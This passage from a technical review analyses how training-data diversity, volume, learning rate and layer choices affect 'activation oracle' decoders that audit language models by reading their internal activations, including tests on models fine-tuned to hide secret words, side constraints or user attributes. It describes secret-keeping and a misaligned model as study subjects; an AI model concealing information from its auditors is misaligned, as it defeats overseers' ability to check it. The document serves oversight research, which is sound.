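The cause of the Claude decoder's high score is unclear because the decoder differs from the others in many ways. Its developers trained all of its weights instead of a small added set, inserted activations by replacing those at a different layer, and read from one layer of the subject model instead of three. Its context prediction task covered only earlier tokens. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain the score, or that Claude may have stored the facts in another way. This is the only case in which a decoder did comparatively well on an unfamiliar task without added variety in its training tasks.

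On a yes-or-no version of PersonaQA, the full mixture clearly beat SPQA alone for all four subject models, including Claude. This version is a weaker test, because the classification data also teach the decoder to answer yes or no, and because the released Qwen decoder scored 60 per cent without any activations in *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*.

### Other choices that move the same scores

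The comparison of mixtures also depends on settings unrelated to the data, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the decoder's weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained Gemma decoders at six learning rates, from one millionth to three ten-thousandths, on both the full mixture and SPQA alone. Scores with the full mixture were fairly stable except at the highest rate, where training went badly. Scores with SPQA alone fluctuated, and on User Gender the best rate gave 91 per cent while the second best gave only 65.

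The decoder trained on the full mixture scores 97 per cent, so the added tasks improve the score by 6 points over the best SPQA-only decoder and by 32 points over the next best. A researcher who tried only one learning rate could have reported either gain.

The full mixture's stability is useful in practice because a developer often has no way to choose the best learning rate for an unfamiliar task. But the stability may come from longer training rather than more varied data. A low learning rate does less harm in a long run than in a short one, and if each run makes one pass over its data, the full mixture gives the decoder almost sixteen times as many updates as SPQA alone. Training on SPQA alone for the same number of updates would help separate these explanations, though the decoder would then see each example many times.

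The choice of activations had an even larger effect on Taboo. When the SPQA-only decoder received one activation instead of the full sequence, its accuracy rose from 4.4 to 21.6 per cent. That activation comes from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, just before the subject model replies. The change requires no extra resources, and it brought the SPQA-only decoder to the level that the decoder trained on the full mixture reached with the full sequence.

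The full-mixture decoder also did noticeably better on Taboo with one activation, so the added tasks probably still help. But the jump from 4.4 to 21 per cent in the table above cannot all be a gain in what the decoder can read, because the SPQA-only decoder could already find the word about a fifth of the time and failed when the useful activation came with many others. The larger mixture may teach the decoder to pick out the relevant activation from a long sequence.

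This SPQA-only decoder differs from the one Pan and colleagues trained. Half of its training examples contained only one to three activations, which prepared it for short inputs, whereas theirs always received a full sequence. A decoder trained their way might not benefit as much.

On the other tests in this comparison (User Gender, Secret Side Constraint and PersonaQA), the full sequence scored higher than a single activation. For User Gender, using only the last ten tokens raised accuracy further, from 97.0 to 99.5 per cent. An auditor who does not already know the secret has no scores to compare when choosing an input, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend the full sequence as the default.

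The choice of layers also affects accuracy. On Llama-3.3-70B, inserting the activations after the decoder's second layer instead of its first raised accuracy on Secret Side Constraint by 11 per cent, more than the 7 points by which the full mixture beat the earlier methods on this test. Reading activations from 75 per cent of the subject model's depth instead of 50 per cent lowered the scores on all three secret-keeping tests but made little difference to classification.

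*Reading Between the Layers* kept the same three kinds of task but gave the decoder activations from three layers at once. On Qwen3-8B, this raised average accuracy on the seven held-out classification sets from about 70 per cent to between 75.6 and 77.5 per cent. Versions trained on only about 400,000 examples still beat the single-layer decoder trained on a million, although each of their examples contained three times as many activations for the same number of token positions. The largest gains were in identifying the language of a text and in telling singular from plural, perhaps because the subject model computes these in layers whose activations the single-layer decoder does not receive.

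The project also found that small changes in the wording of a question could reverse the decoder's answer. In one demonstration with a misaligned model, the decoder answered "Yes" when asked whether the model provides harmful information, but "No" when the same question began with "Hi". Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem on the secret-keeping tests by writing two questions for each test and choosing the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. This tuning was modest, but it means the scores are for a decoder given a well-chosen question.

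The number of trained weights affects some tests and not others. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* used nearly the same training mixture on Qwen3-8B but trained only about 295,000 weights, one six-hundredth as many as in the original decoder. The small decoder's accuracy was close to the original's on Taboo but much lower on PersonaQA. Collecting the activations from a different, "primed" text raised its PersonaQA score from 6.8 to 11.5 per cent. This increase is more than half as large as the gain of about 9 points that the open models got from training on the full mixture.

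### More variety without better auditing

Karvonen and colleagues also tried training tasks based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into a small number of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as sports stadiums. The researchers trained three on Qwen3-8B, one for each layer the decoder reads. Each had 65,000 features, of which about 80 were active for a typical token.

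They then built two kinds of task in which the decoder receives the vector for a single feature instead of an activation. In the first, the decoder had to answer yes-or-no questions about the feature. GPT-5 mini helped to produce and check explanations of the features. About 45,000 explanations passed the check, and four questions about each gave 180,000 training examples. For the stadium feature, the four questions might be whether it relates to sports, stadiums, libraries and hospitals. In the second, the decoder had to reproduce the five passages of text that activate a feature most strongly. This task covered 60,000 features in each of the three layers, or 180,000 in all.

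The new data therefore added both variety and volume, and was comparable in size to the whole classification set. The decoder became much better at describing features and modestly better on some of the held-out classification sets. But it barely improved on the auditing tests, and some scores fell slightly. The researchers left the new tasks out of the final mixture because they made training more complicated and the explanations alone had cost about $1,000.

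Training on feature vectors may have failed to help because the vectors are too unlike the activations in the tests. A feature vector represents one concept in isolation, but the activation at the start of a Taboo model's reply mixes the secret word with everything else the model is representing. Training on isolated concepts may do little to teach a decoder to separate them. This explanation is more plausible than a lack of room for improvement, because Qwen3-8B is the model on which the other added tasks helped most, and its decoder was still far from perfect on PersonaQA. The experiments were preliminary and covered a single model, so they do not rule out a benefit from another version of the same idea.

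The rising curves for the twelve comparisons include the tasks that the researchers kept, but not the sparse-autoencoder tasks, which brought little or no gain on auditing. Adding those tasks as a further step would probably have flattened the curves at the end, even though it would have increased both the number of examples and the number of kinds of task.

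## Diversity against volume at a fixed number of examples

Whenever Karvonen and colleagues added a kind of task to their training mixture, they also added hundreds of thousands of examples. To separate the effects of diversity and volume, they compared three decoders on Qwen3-8B. One was trained on 400,000 examples of SPQA and classification, another on 400,000 examples of those two tasks and context prediction, and the third on the full million examples of all three. At 400,000 examples, the decoder trained with context prediction beat the one trained without it on most tests, and the decoder trained on the full million did better still.

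Karvonen and colleagues conclude that diversity and volume both help. In the paper they say that the experiment only partly separates the two, but they omit this qualification from their summary for Anthropic. The result suggests that context prediction examples helped this decoder more than the examples they replaced, but it is much weaker evidence about diversity in general.

### The three training sets

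| Training set | SPQA | Classification | Context prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64,000 | 336,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Truncated mixture | 25,600 | 134,400 | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| Full mixture | 64,000 | 336,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

The truncated mixture is a smaller sample of the full one. Context prediction makes up 60 per cent of it, or 240,000 examples, leaving 160,000 for the other two tasks. The paper does not give the split between those two, so the table's figures for them are based on the assumption that sampling shrank both by the same proportion.

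Karvonen and colleagues chart the scores, but their text doesn't give the sizes of the gains or name the tests on which the truncated mixture failed to improve. They also don't mention repeated training runs. This makes "most evaluation metrics" hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, the tests for Qwen3-8B include held-out classification, Taboo, and the open-ended and yes-or-no versions of PersonaQA. If the comparison uses these four, "most" means three. If the two decoders were equally good and each test were an independent coin toss, the truncated mixture would win at least three of the four about 31 per cent of the time.

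One of the four, yes-or-no PersonaQA, may also be noisier than the others. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* reports a suspected bug in the released code that makes the cases with the answer "No" vary unintentionally. Two decoders may therefore be tested on slightly different cases.

### What the swap changes

The baseline and the truncated mixture have the same number of examples, so one pass through either in batches of 16 gives the decoder 25,000 updates. The comparison is fair in these two respects, and clearly better than the experiment that kept adding data.

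Making room for context prediction meant removing about 38,400 SPQA examples and 201,600 classification examples. The measured gain is therefore the benefit of adding context prediction minus the loss from removing those examples. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the decoder improved despite losing much of its question-answering training data, which makes the result look stronger.

The loss may have been small, though. The classification data contain about 42,000 different texts, with an average of eight examples each. If sampling keeps 40 per cent of the examples at random, the chance of losing all eight examples of a text is 0.6⁸, or 1.7 per cent. The truncated mixture would therefore still contain about 98 per cent of the texts. Most of the lost examples were further questions about those texts, or the same questions with activations from other positions and layers.

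Context prediction examples repeat themselves less. According to *Reading Between the Layers*, the full set draws 200,000 positions independently for each of the three layers, from a very large supply of web pages and conversations. So the decoder probably learned from several times as much distinct text, although the number of examples stayed at 400,000. If volume means the number of distinct texts, the truncated mixture probably has more volume as well as more variety.

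The truncated mixture also has longer answers on average. The paper gives two ranges for the length of a context prediction answer, which imply averages of 25.5 and 10.5 tokens. If SPQA answers average 30 tokens, which is a guess, and yes-or-no answers take one, the baseline trains the decoder on about 2.3 million answer tokens, and the truncated mixture trains it on 7.0 million or 3.4 million, depending on which range is right. The decoder could therefore be training on about three times as much answer text with the truncated mixture, even though the number of examples is the same.

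A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the truncated mixture has fewer yes-or-no answers. The answer is "Yes" or "No" in about 34 per cent of its examples, compared with 84 per cent of the baseline's. Taboo and the open-ended version of PersonaQA both require the decoder to produce a specific word, so a decoder with less yes-or-no training might do better on them even if it reads activations no more accurately. Similarly, when Karvonen and colleagues varied the learning rate with Claude Haiku 3.5, scores on yes-or-no and open-ended tests sometimes moved in opposite directions. If the tests that failed to improve were mostly yes-or-no ones, a change in answering style would be a plausible cause.

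An experimenter could check this by rewriting the baseline's classification questions to require a short answer in words. "Is this statement in the present tense?" would become "What tense is this statement in?" The texts and the information in the activations would stay the same. If the rewritten baseline matched the truncated mixture, the benefit would have come from the form of the answers.

The choice of learning rate may also have affected the comparison. On Gemma-2-9B, scores depended much more on the learning rate with SPQA alone than with the full mixture. Karvonen and colleagues did not report such a test for SPQA and classification together, or for any mixture on Qwen3-8B. The baseline's sensitivity might fall between the two, in which case a better rate could close some of the gap.

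### From 400,000 examples to a million

The full mixture has 2.5 times as many examples of each task as the truncated one, so the proportions stay the same. This is the cleaner of the two comparisons because no task loses examples. However, it still combines more data with longer training, since the number of updates rises from 25,000 to 62,500. Training on the truncated mixture for two and a half passes would give the same number of updates without new examples. If the resulting decoder performed as well as the one trained on the full mixture, collecting more data would have been unnecessary.

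The extra data also add more new material for context prediction than for classification. The decoder gets 360,000 more context-prediction examples from new positions, while its 201,600 extra classification examples include hardly any new texts. Most of the benefit of volume may therefore come from context prediction, but the experiment can't confirm this because it increases everything at once.

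### The missing combination

The experiment varies two things, each with two settings, which makes four possible combinations. Karvonen and colleagues compare three of them.

| | 400,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SPQA and classification only | Baseline | Missing |
| With context prediction | Truncated mixture | Full mixture |

The comparison lacks a decoder trained on a million examples without context prediction. Its score would show whether more examples of the other tasks also help, and whether context prediction still makes a difference when those tasks have plenty of examples.

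Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline scores 10 on some test, the truncated mixture 14 and the full mixture 20. Adding context prediction while keeping the total at 400,000 examples adds 4 points, and increasing the volume adds another 6, but how to interpret those gains depends on the missing score. The last column of the table below shows how much SPQA and classification data would be needed to match the truncated mixture's score, as a multiple of the baseline's 400,000 examples. It assumes that multiplying the data by a given factor always adds the same number of points.

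| Missing score | Gain from volume without context prediction | Gain from context prediction at a million examples | Data needed to match the truncated mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 9 | 39 times |
| 16 | 6 | 4 | 1.8 times |
| 22 | 12 | −2 | 1.4 times |

If the missing score is 11, more examples help little unless the mixture includes context prediction. If it is 16, the gains from volume and from context prediction add up. If it is 22, training on a million examples of SPQA and classification alone would have worked better, and context prediction was useful only while data were scarce. The results that Karvonen and colleagues report are equally consistent with all three scores.

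Training the missing decoder would take little compute, since the full Qwen3-8B run took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU. Finding the data would be harder, because the baseline already uses every SPQA and classification example in the full set. The experimenter would have to write new questions, add new texts or take activations from more positions in the old texts, and each would increase volume in a different way.

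*Reading Between the Layers* tried the easiest of these options on decoders that read several layers at once. It kept 200,000 context prediction examples and 64,000 SPQA examples, and increased the classification examples from 126,000 to as many as 756,000 by sampling new positions in the same texts. This expanded the whole training set from 390,000 examples to about a million. The six-layer decoders on Qwen3-4B were 8.7 to 11.4 points more accurate than the original single-layer decoder on unfamiliar classification tasks, and their accuracy rose with more resampling.

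So the extra volume added at most about 2.7 points, even though the test was closely related to the task that received the extra data. This makes it less likely that the missing decoder would gain much from resampling alone. The evidence is indirect, because these decoders were all trained on context prediction and a different design might respond differently. It also does not cover Taboo, PersonaQA or extra volume from new texts.

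### Why the gains cannot be ranked

Even exact scores would not show whether diversity matters more than volume, because the answer depends on the size of the steps the experimenter chose. The two steps have no common unit, since one introduces a task and the other multiplies the data by 2.5. In the invented example, the extra data adds 6 points and the new task adds 4, so volume seems to matter more. But if multiplying the data by a given factor always adds the same number of points, going from 800,000 examples to a million would add only about 1.5 points, and diversity would seem to matter more.

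One way to put the gains on the same scale is to convert the benefit of context prediction into the amount of ordinary data that would give the same improvement, as in the last column of the table above. A developer could then compare the cost of a new task with the cost of 1.8 or 39 times as much data. Calculating this figure requires the missing score, and preferably several scores at different data volumes.

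Even with a common unit, we couldn't tell whether diversity itself helped, because Karvonen and colleagues added only one task. Context prediction is new to the mixture, but it also has longer answers, uses different text and requires no labels, and any of these properties could explain the improvement. Researchers would have to try adding other tasks to find out.

### General skill or better task

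One possible explanation is that training on more kinds of task teaches the decoder a general skill. A decoder trained on a few kinds of question can learn a separate shortcut for each, such as a direction in the activations that indicates positive sentiment. With more kinds of task, separate shortcuts become less useful, and the decoder has to learn to turn an arbitrary activation into words. That skill would carry over to secret words and invented people, which do not appear in its training.

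Karvonen and colleagues lean towards this view in an online discussion of their paper. They compare their decoders with an earlier method that trains a model to describe how fine-tuning has changed its own weights. That method generalised poorly to new kinds of behaviour, and they attribute their decoders' better generalisation mainly to larger and more diverse training data, though they say model size may also play a role. The comparison is only suggestive because the two methods differ in many ways. It also doesn't separate the effects of data volume and diversity, as the Qwen3-8B experiment tried to do.

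The other reading is that context prediction is a better task. In the same discussion, one of the researchers explains why it might be. Recovering a passage is trivial for a model that can see it but difficult for one that has only a few activations, which makes it useful practice. The decoder also gets much more feedback from each example. A yes-or-no answer with balanced labels supplies at most one bit of information, whereas a 25-token passage usually supplies dozens, although the decoder could guess some of the passage without any activations. If this reading is right, replacing classification with context prediction would help even if the number of tasks stayed the same.

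The researcher calls this way of making tasks harder "a bit of a 'trick'" and suspects that the benefit may be limited. If so, a developer who credits variety should invent more kinds of task, while one who credits context prediction should scale it up until the gains stop, then look for another task with similar properties.

The existing evidence slightly favours the second reading. When Karvonen and colleagues added tasks based on sparse autoencoders, the mixture became more varied but the decoder barely improved at auditing, so the kind of task matters and variety alone is not enough. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also found that the released decoders showed useful signal mainly in settings close to their training, including predicting nearby tokens. A strong general skill should have helped in less familiar settings too. But both readings could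 be true, since context prediction could be an unusually good task and also work better alongside others.

Training a decoder on 400,000 examples of context prediction alone would help distinguish them. If it matched the truncated mixture on open-ended tests, the other tasks would add little there. If it did worse than both the truncated mixture and the baseline, the combination of tasks would matter more than the quality of context prediction. However, a decoder trained only to predict text might fail to answer questions because it hasn't practiced the format. Giving every decoder the same short period of question-answering practice would reduce this problem.

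### An experiment that could decide

A more general answer requires many tasks, so that the results do not depend on any one of them. An experimenter might train decoders on 1, 2, 4, 8 or all 16 of a set of tasks with answers of similar length. For each number of tasks, she would use totals of 100,000, 400,000 and 1.6 million examples, divided equally among the tasks. She would repeat every combination five times, changing the random seed, which sets the decoder's starting values and the order of the examples. She would also choose the tasks at random each time, except when using all 16.

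She could then summarise the scores with a formula such as:

S = c + a · log₂N + b · log₂T

S is the score, N the total number of examples and T the number of tasks. c sets the starting level, a is the gain from doubling the examples, and b is the gain from doubling the tasks while the total stays fixed. If a were 2 points and b were 3, doubling the tasks would raise the score as much as 1.5 doublings of the data, or about 2.8 times as many examples. Diversity and volume can therefore be compared directly, at least for tasks like the 16 in the pool. The formula assumes that the gain from more examples is the same for any number of tasks, and that the gain from more tasks is the same for any total. She could check this because every number of tasks appears with every total.

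At the speed of the original Qwen3-8B run, training the 75 decoders would take about 525 hours on one H100. This is about fifty times the compute used for the original decoder, but a modest amount for a research group that trains language models.

The experimenter would also have to guard against training tasks that closely resemble the tests. A larger set of tasks is more likely to include a near match, which could raise the score without any general skill. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) addresses this in small networks trained on arithmetic. It uses 30 models, covering five task counts from 1 to 16, two network designs and three seeds, plus nine control models. One test asks for the number before a given number, so some of the controls leave out the training task of finding the number after it. Another control doubles the length of training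 with 16 tasks, so that each task gets as much practice as it does with eight. For activation decoders, removing near matches would mean leaving out training questions about the gender of people in a text before testing whether the decoder can tell that a historical figure was male.

Research on instruction tuning, which trains language models to follow written instructions, offers a template for comparing diversity with volume. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) varied the number of different instructions while keeping the total number of examples fixed, using artificial tasks on strings of symbols. Models did better on unseen instructions when trained on more instructions with fewer examples of each. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, likewise found that models generalised once the tasks were diverse enough, even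 with very few examples of each. But *SMART* (2024), which selects data for instruction tuning, found that performance peaked after a few representative tasks were added and then declined as more were added. This suggests that the benefit of more tasks depends on the order in which they are added. These results may not carry over to activations, because all three studies concern text instructions and a decoder must also learn to read an unfamiliar kind of input. The effect of order is still a good reason to choose tasks at random for each run, instead of always adding context prediction last.

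## Changing what the data contains at a fixed token budget

Karvonen and colleagues varied how many kinds of task a decoder trains on, while Bauer and colleagues kept the three original kinds and changed their content. Bauer and colleagues trained each decoder on Qwen3-8B for 50 million tokens, replaced one part of the original training recipe at a time, and scored the decoders on a new set of tests, AObench. Replacing the SPQA questions with better ones raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310.

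All the changes combined raised the score to 0.435. About a third to a half of that improvement came from supplying activations from more layers and inserting them more strongly, so only part of it is evidence about the effect of changing the data.

### What AObench measures

Bauer and colleagues wanted tests that an ideal decoder could pass but that would be hard to pass by text inversion. The table describes six of them.

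| Test | What the decoder has to do |
|---|---|
| Exam answers | Predict which answer the subject model would give to a multiple-choice question if it had to stop reasoning and respond at once |
| Hidden numbers | Name the numbers in an arithmetic equation |
| Backtracking | Predict whether the subject model is about to revise its line of reasoning |
| Problem domain | Identify the subject the text is about |
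| Specificity | Describe the model's reasoning in concrete terms that could turn out to be false |
| Context | Give different answers when the same tokens follow different earlier text |

Other tests cover sycophancy and missing information, and the Taboo word and persona tests come from Karvonen and colleagues. The context test is the most direct check on text inversion because its activations come from identical tokens, so a decoder that recovers only those tokens will give the same answer each time.

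The tests have different scales, which makes a plain average misleading. A decoder that guesses gets an AUC of 0.5 on a yes-or-no test but close to zero when it has to name a number. The usual remedy is to adjust each score for chance:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

An AUC of 0.83 becomes 0.33 / 0.5 = 0.66, and guessing scores zero on every test. The baseline's score of 0.244 is therefore about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect result. A perfect result may be impossible, though, because a model interrupted halfway through a problem may not yet have an answer for the decoder to find.

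### Questions from a split chain of thought

Bauer and colleagues had three complaints about the SPQA data. The questions ask about details of a complicated prompt, and the activations often may not contain those details in any retrievable form. The questions also ask about the user's instructions rather than the subject model's own reasoning, and an outdated model wrote them. The first complaint is the most serious for training. If the answer isn't in the activations, the decoder can lower its loss only by learning what answers are usually like, which teaches it to be vague or to guess.

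They built their replacement from the subject model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering:

1. The subject model works on a problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, reads the reasoning and splits it into a first part and a second part.
3. Sonnet writes a question about the second part. Its instructions are to make the question hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations there.
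4. The decoder receives activations from the first part only and trains to give the answer.

Suppose the model fails to factor an equation and the first part ends with "That doesn't work." In the second part, the model draws a graph. Sonnet might write the question "What will the model try next?" The text of the first part is consistent with several answers, but the activations may already indicate which is more likely.

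Sonnet writes its questions from text alone, without access to the activations, so some may still be unanswerable. The subject model's wording is also partly random. If it would have drawn a graph in six out of ten continuations and completed the square in the other four, even a perfect decoder could not determine which continuation Sonnet was given. An experimenter could reduce this problem by generating several continuations and keeping only the questions whose answer stays the same in most of them.

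Bauer and colleagues also changed the data for context prediction. They replaced the baseline's web pages, which came from FineWeb, with chains of thought written by Qwen3-8B, as *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* had recommended in March 2026. A human chose the next words on a web page, so a decoder can predict them about as well from the preceding text as from the subject model's activations. When the subject model wrote the text, its activations helped determine the next words. The change raised the score only to 0.274, although the argument for it is reasonable.

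### Gains from data, layers and injection

| Change to the baseline | AObench score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | |
| New conversational questions | 0.310 | 0.066 |
| The model's own text for context prediction | 0.274 | 0.030 |
| Layer 22 instead of layer 18 | about 0.27 | 0.025 |
| Layers 21 to 25 together | about 0.29 or 0.32 | 0.05 or 0.075 |
| Everything, with stronger injection | 0.435 | 0.191 |

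The fifth row has two values because Bauer and colleagues report a gain of 0.05 from five layers but don't make clear whether it is relative to layer 18 or layer 22.

The first two changes concern data, and their separate gains add up to 0.096, half of the total. Their combined gain is probably a little smaller, because both introduce the subject model's own reasoning. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the new questions may already supply some of what the new text adds.

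Bauer and colleagues ran each data experiment with three random seeds and show 95 per cent intervals for the averages. With so few runs, a 95 per cent interval for the difference between two recipes extends about 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds in either direction. The gain of 0.030 is therefore distinguishable from zero only if that standard deviation is below about 0.013, and the gain of 0.066 only if it is below about 0.029. These intervals cover chance variation in training but not the choice of test questions. They add that the order of the recipes was stable across seeds and small variations.

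The benefit of reading several layers is less certain. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bauer and colleagues write that it lowers the training loss but does not lead to "substantial uplift in downstream evaluations", yet the full paper presents it as one of the main improvements. *Reading Between the Layers* found larger benefits on classification, but it supplied activations from a single token position. AObench normally uses at least 20 positions, so some of the information in the extra layers may already be available from other tokens.

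The stronger injection is applied when the decoder answers questions and doesn't change its training. In the original method, the copied vector has the same length as the decoder's own activation. If the two are roughly perpendicular, their sum is √2, or about 1.41, times as long as that activation. The new setting stretches the sum to twice the activation's length, according to ceselder's *qwen3-8b-ao-v3-best-steering2p0-seed7*, a model card for one of the decoders released with the paper. Another of ceselder's cards, *qwen3-8b-ao-v3-best-steering2p0*, gives an average of 0.414 over four seeds without the stretching and 0.437 for a single seed with it. Using the paper's figure of 0.435, the gain is about 0.02.

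A difference in learning rate may also explain part of the final improvement. Bauer and colleagues say that they matched learning rates, and their charts for the layer and text experiments give a rate of 0.00001, but the card from ceselder lists 0.00003 for the full recipe. If both figures are right, the best decoder was trained at three times the baseline's learning rate. Karvonen and colleagues found that changing the rate could raise or lower the score of a decoder trained only on SPQA by many points.

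Training time and the number of activations the decoder receives can still vary at a fixed token budget. Reading five layers instead of one requires five placeholders for each token position, which makes the prompts longer and training slower. It also gives the decoder five times as many activations per position.

### Better scores near the training data

The increase from 0.244 to 0.435 is nearly 80 per cent, but Bauer and colleagues call the improvements in capability "marginal" and stress that the new decoder is easier to use. The scores for vagueness and hallucination help to explain this. The adjusted score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, mostly because of the new questions and the additional layers. The new questions at first made hallucinations more common. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the decoder making more specific claims, which are easier to catch when they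 are wrong. Apart from that step, the hallucination score (higher is better) rose steadily from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. More than a third of that improvement came from stronger injection, which raised the score from 79 to 85 per cent.

Another reason for caution is that some of the new decoder's advantage may come from training data that resemble the tests more closely than the baseline's data do. Several AObench tests concern what a model is doing in the middle of its reasoning. The new decoder did not train on the test questions, but it did train on chains of thought, whereas the baseline trained on system prompts, yes-or-no questions and web pages.

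An outside experiment suggests that the new data do shift a decoder's strengths. In the model card *qwen3.6-35b-a3b-ao*, stanleytheli compares the two recipes on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

| Test | Original recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.756 | 0.911 |
| Specificity | 0.614 | 0.858 |
| Exam answers (AUC) | 0.722 | 0.856 |
| Hidden numbers | 0.040 | 0.127 |
| Avoiding obvious errors | 0.747 | 0.738 |
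| Sycophancy (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.557 |
| System prompts (two judge scores) | 4.55 and 4.68 | 3.64 and 3.48 |

The improvement on the context test is encouraging, because learning to write more confidently would not produce it. But the decoder became clearly worse at answering questions about system prompts, which the original recipe includes in training and the new one leaves out. On this evidence, replacing SPQA improved some abilities but weakened another. AObench's average would barely reflect that loss, because few of its tests concern system prompts.

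The comparison cannot show how much of each change comes from the data, because the new decoder also reads five layers instead of one and has more trainable weights. It trained on 1.47 million examples with about 180 million tokens of answers, far more than the 50 million tokens in the controlled experiments.

### Falling loss and early gains

Bauer and colleagues' warning that a falling loss need not bring capability applies especially to context prediction, which they say "demonstrates a very strong scaling law", though they give no exponent. The decoder can keep getting better at predicting punctuation, common phrases and the endings of half-finished words long after it has stopped learning about what the subject model is planning, and only learning about those plans helps with most of AObench.

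The multi-layer decoders described in the ICML abstract also had lower training loss but did little better on the tests, possibly for a different reason. Additional layers may make it easier to recover the exact words of a passage, while one layer may already provide the information needed to answer an exam question or identify a secret.

An experimenter could measure how far loss and capability diverge by saving checkpoints throughout a decoder's training and scoring each on AObench. If the score rose whenever the loss fell, the loss would be a usable guide to capability, at least for that data mixture. If the score levelled off while the loss kept falling, further training on context prediction would be a poor use of compute.

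Bauer and colleagues report that most of the uplift on their evaluations had appeared after 10 per cent of training, which they equate with about 200,000 tokens. These figures do not match, because a tenth of a 50-million-token run is 5 million tokens. They may have been thinking of shorter trial runs of 2 million tokens, or they may have meant 200,000 examples, since 2 million examples of 25 tokens each would make 50 million tokens.

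At the speed of Karvonen and colleagues' Qwen3-8B run, training on 5 million tokens would take about 45 minutes on one H100 GPU, and 200,000 tokens would take about two minutes. With either amount, a developer could test a new training task quickly. Bauer and colleagues recommend such short tests because a developer can usually tell whether a task helps without training until the gains stop.

Longer training could still be useful despite their observation. Suppose a decoder's score rises by 0.20 over 50 million tokens, with 0.12 of that coming in the first 5 million. The remaining 45 million tokens add only 0.08, but this could still be worth having. If the curve kept flattening, another tenfold increase, to 500 million tokens, would add less than 0.08. Bauer and colleagues expect scores to improve with more training, because their decoders saw fewer tokens than the original one. They also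 consider the ranking of the recipes stable at 50 million tokens. However, short tests could favour a task that helps quickly over one whose benefits build up slowly.

### Training on preferences instead

A developer can train on a different objective if predicting the next token rewards the wrong things. Bauer and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to try to improve instruction-following and reduce vagueness and hallucination. DPO shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The results were hard to stabilise, and the decoder often collapsed into a narrow range of answers. A judge model also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the decoder's own answers, raised some scores and lowered others.

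*Faithful Activation Verbalization* had more success with DPO in September 2026. Its decoder reconstructs the text behind an activation, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama as both subject and decoder, ordinary training gave an overall score of 0.458. One round of DPO raised this to 0.511 and four rounds to 0.608. Ordinary training on the preferred reconstructions alone helped only slightly, so most of the benefit came from comparing better and worse reconstructions.

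This task was easier to judge than Bauer and colleagues' task, because the judge could compare each reconstruction with the original text. Their judge had no such reference for checking claims about what a model was thinking. The Llama decoder also showed signs of the problem they had met, as the share of its outputs consisting largely of repeated phrases rose from 0.6 per cent before DPO to 28 per cent after four rounds. The same model supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences.

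### Narrow tasks and the order of training

Bauer and colleagues had first hoped to improve the decoder by training it on specific problems. They took these from *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of difficult questions about chains of thought, most with yes-or-no answers. The collection tests each method both on data like its training data and on unfamiliar data. For some of the tasks, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found no method that worked.

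On these tasks, Bauer and colleagues' decoders matched linear probes quite consistently but never significantly beat them. A linear probe has a few thousand weights, one for each number in the activation, whereas the decoder has billions. A decoder can in principle learn the same calculation and more complicated ones, so a tie means its extra capacity brought no measurable benefit.

One explanation is that the activations contain little relevant information beyond what a probe can extract, in which case neither a larger decoder nor more training data would help on these tasks. Another is that the training sets were too small for the decoder to learn anything more complicated. Training both methods on more data would help distinguish these explanations, because if the decoder was limited by scarce data, it should eventually outperform the probe.

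A decoder that only ties with a probe still has some value, because it can answer many questions, while a probe answers only the one it was trained on. But this advantage depends on training that improves performance broadly, and training on the narrow tasks did not. Bauer and colleagues advise developers to look for tasks that raise scores across evaluations and can supply large amounts of data.

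They also trained on one task after another to see which tasks helped, but the decoder lost its ability on tasks missing from the current stage, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They recommend taking at least 10 per cent of the data at every stage from other tasks. A mixed schedule, with 90 per cent context prediction and 10 per cent conversational questions in the first pass and the reverse in the second, avoided long gaps without either task but brought no meaningful improvement.

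### More activations at question time

Some scores rise without further training when the decoder is given activations from more tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked the original Activation Oracle why the subject model was about to backtrack. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the final token's activation, and 2.10 when it was given activations from the last 50 tokens. If the scale starts at 1, this closes about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. The whole new recipe produced a comparable improvement on AObench, although that result is an average over many tasks and the backtracking result comes from only one.

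This is likely because the subject model's uncertainty builds up over many tokens. Bauer and colleagues also found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied. But on Taboo, Karvonen and colleagues' decoders did better with one well-chosen activation than with the full sequence, perhaps because a secret word, unlike an explanation of uncertainty, is concentrated in one place.

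For this reason, scaling experiments have to keep the number of activations the decoder reads constant. A developer who compared an old decoder reading one position with a new one reading 50 could mistake the benefit of a larger input for that of better training.

Asking the same question several times can also make the answers more reliable. On Taboo, 46.6 per cent of single answers were correct. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers for each item and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. They accepted answers for 19.4 per cent of the items, and 94.3 per cent of those answers were correct. This gives accepted, correct answers for about 18 per cent of all items, well under half as many as the decoder gets right on a single try. Agreement therefore helps users decide which answers to believe, but it does not make the decoder better at reading activations.

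### The case for more conversational data

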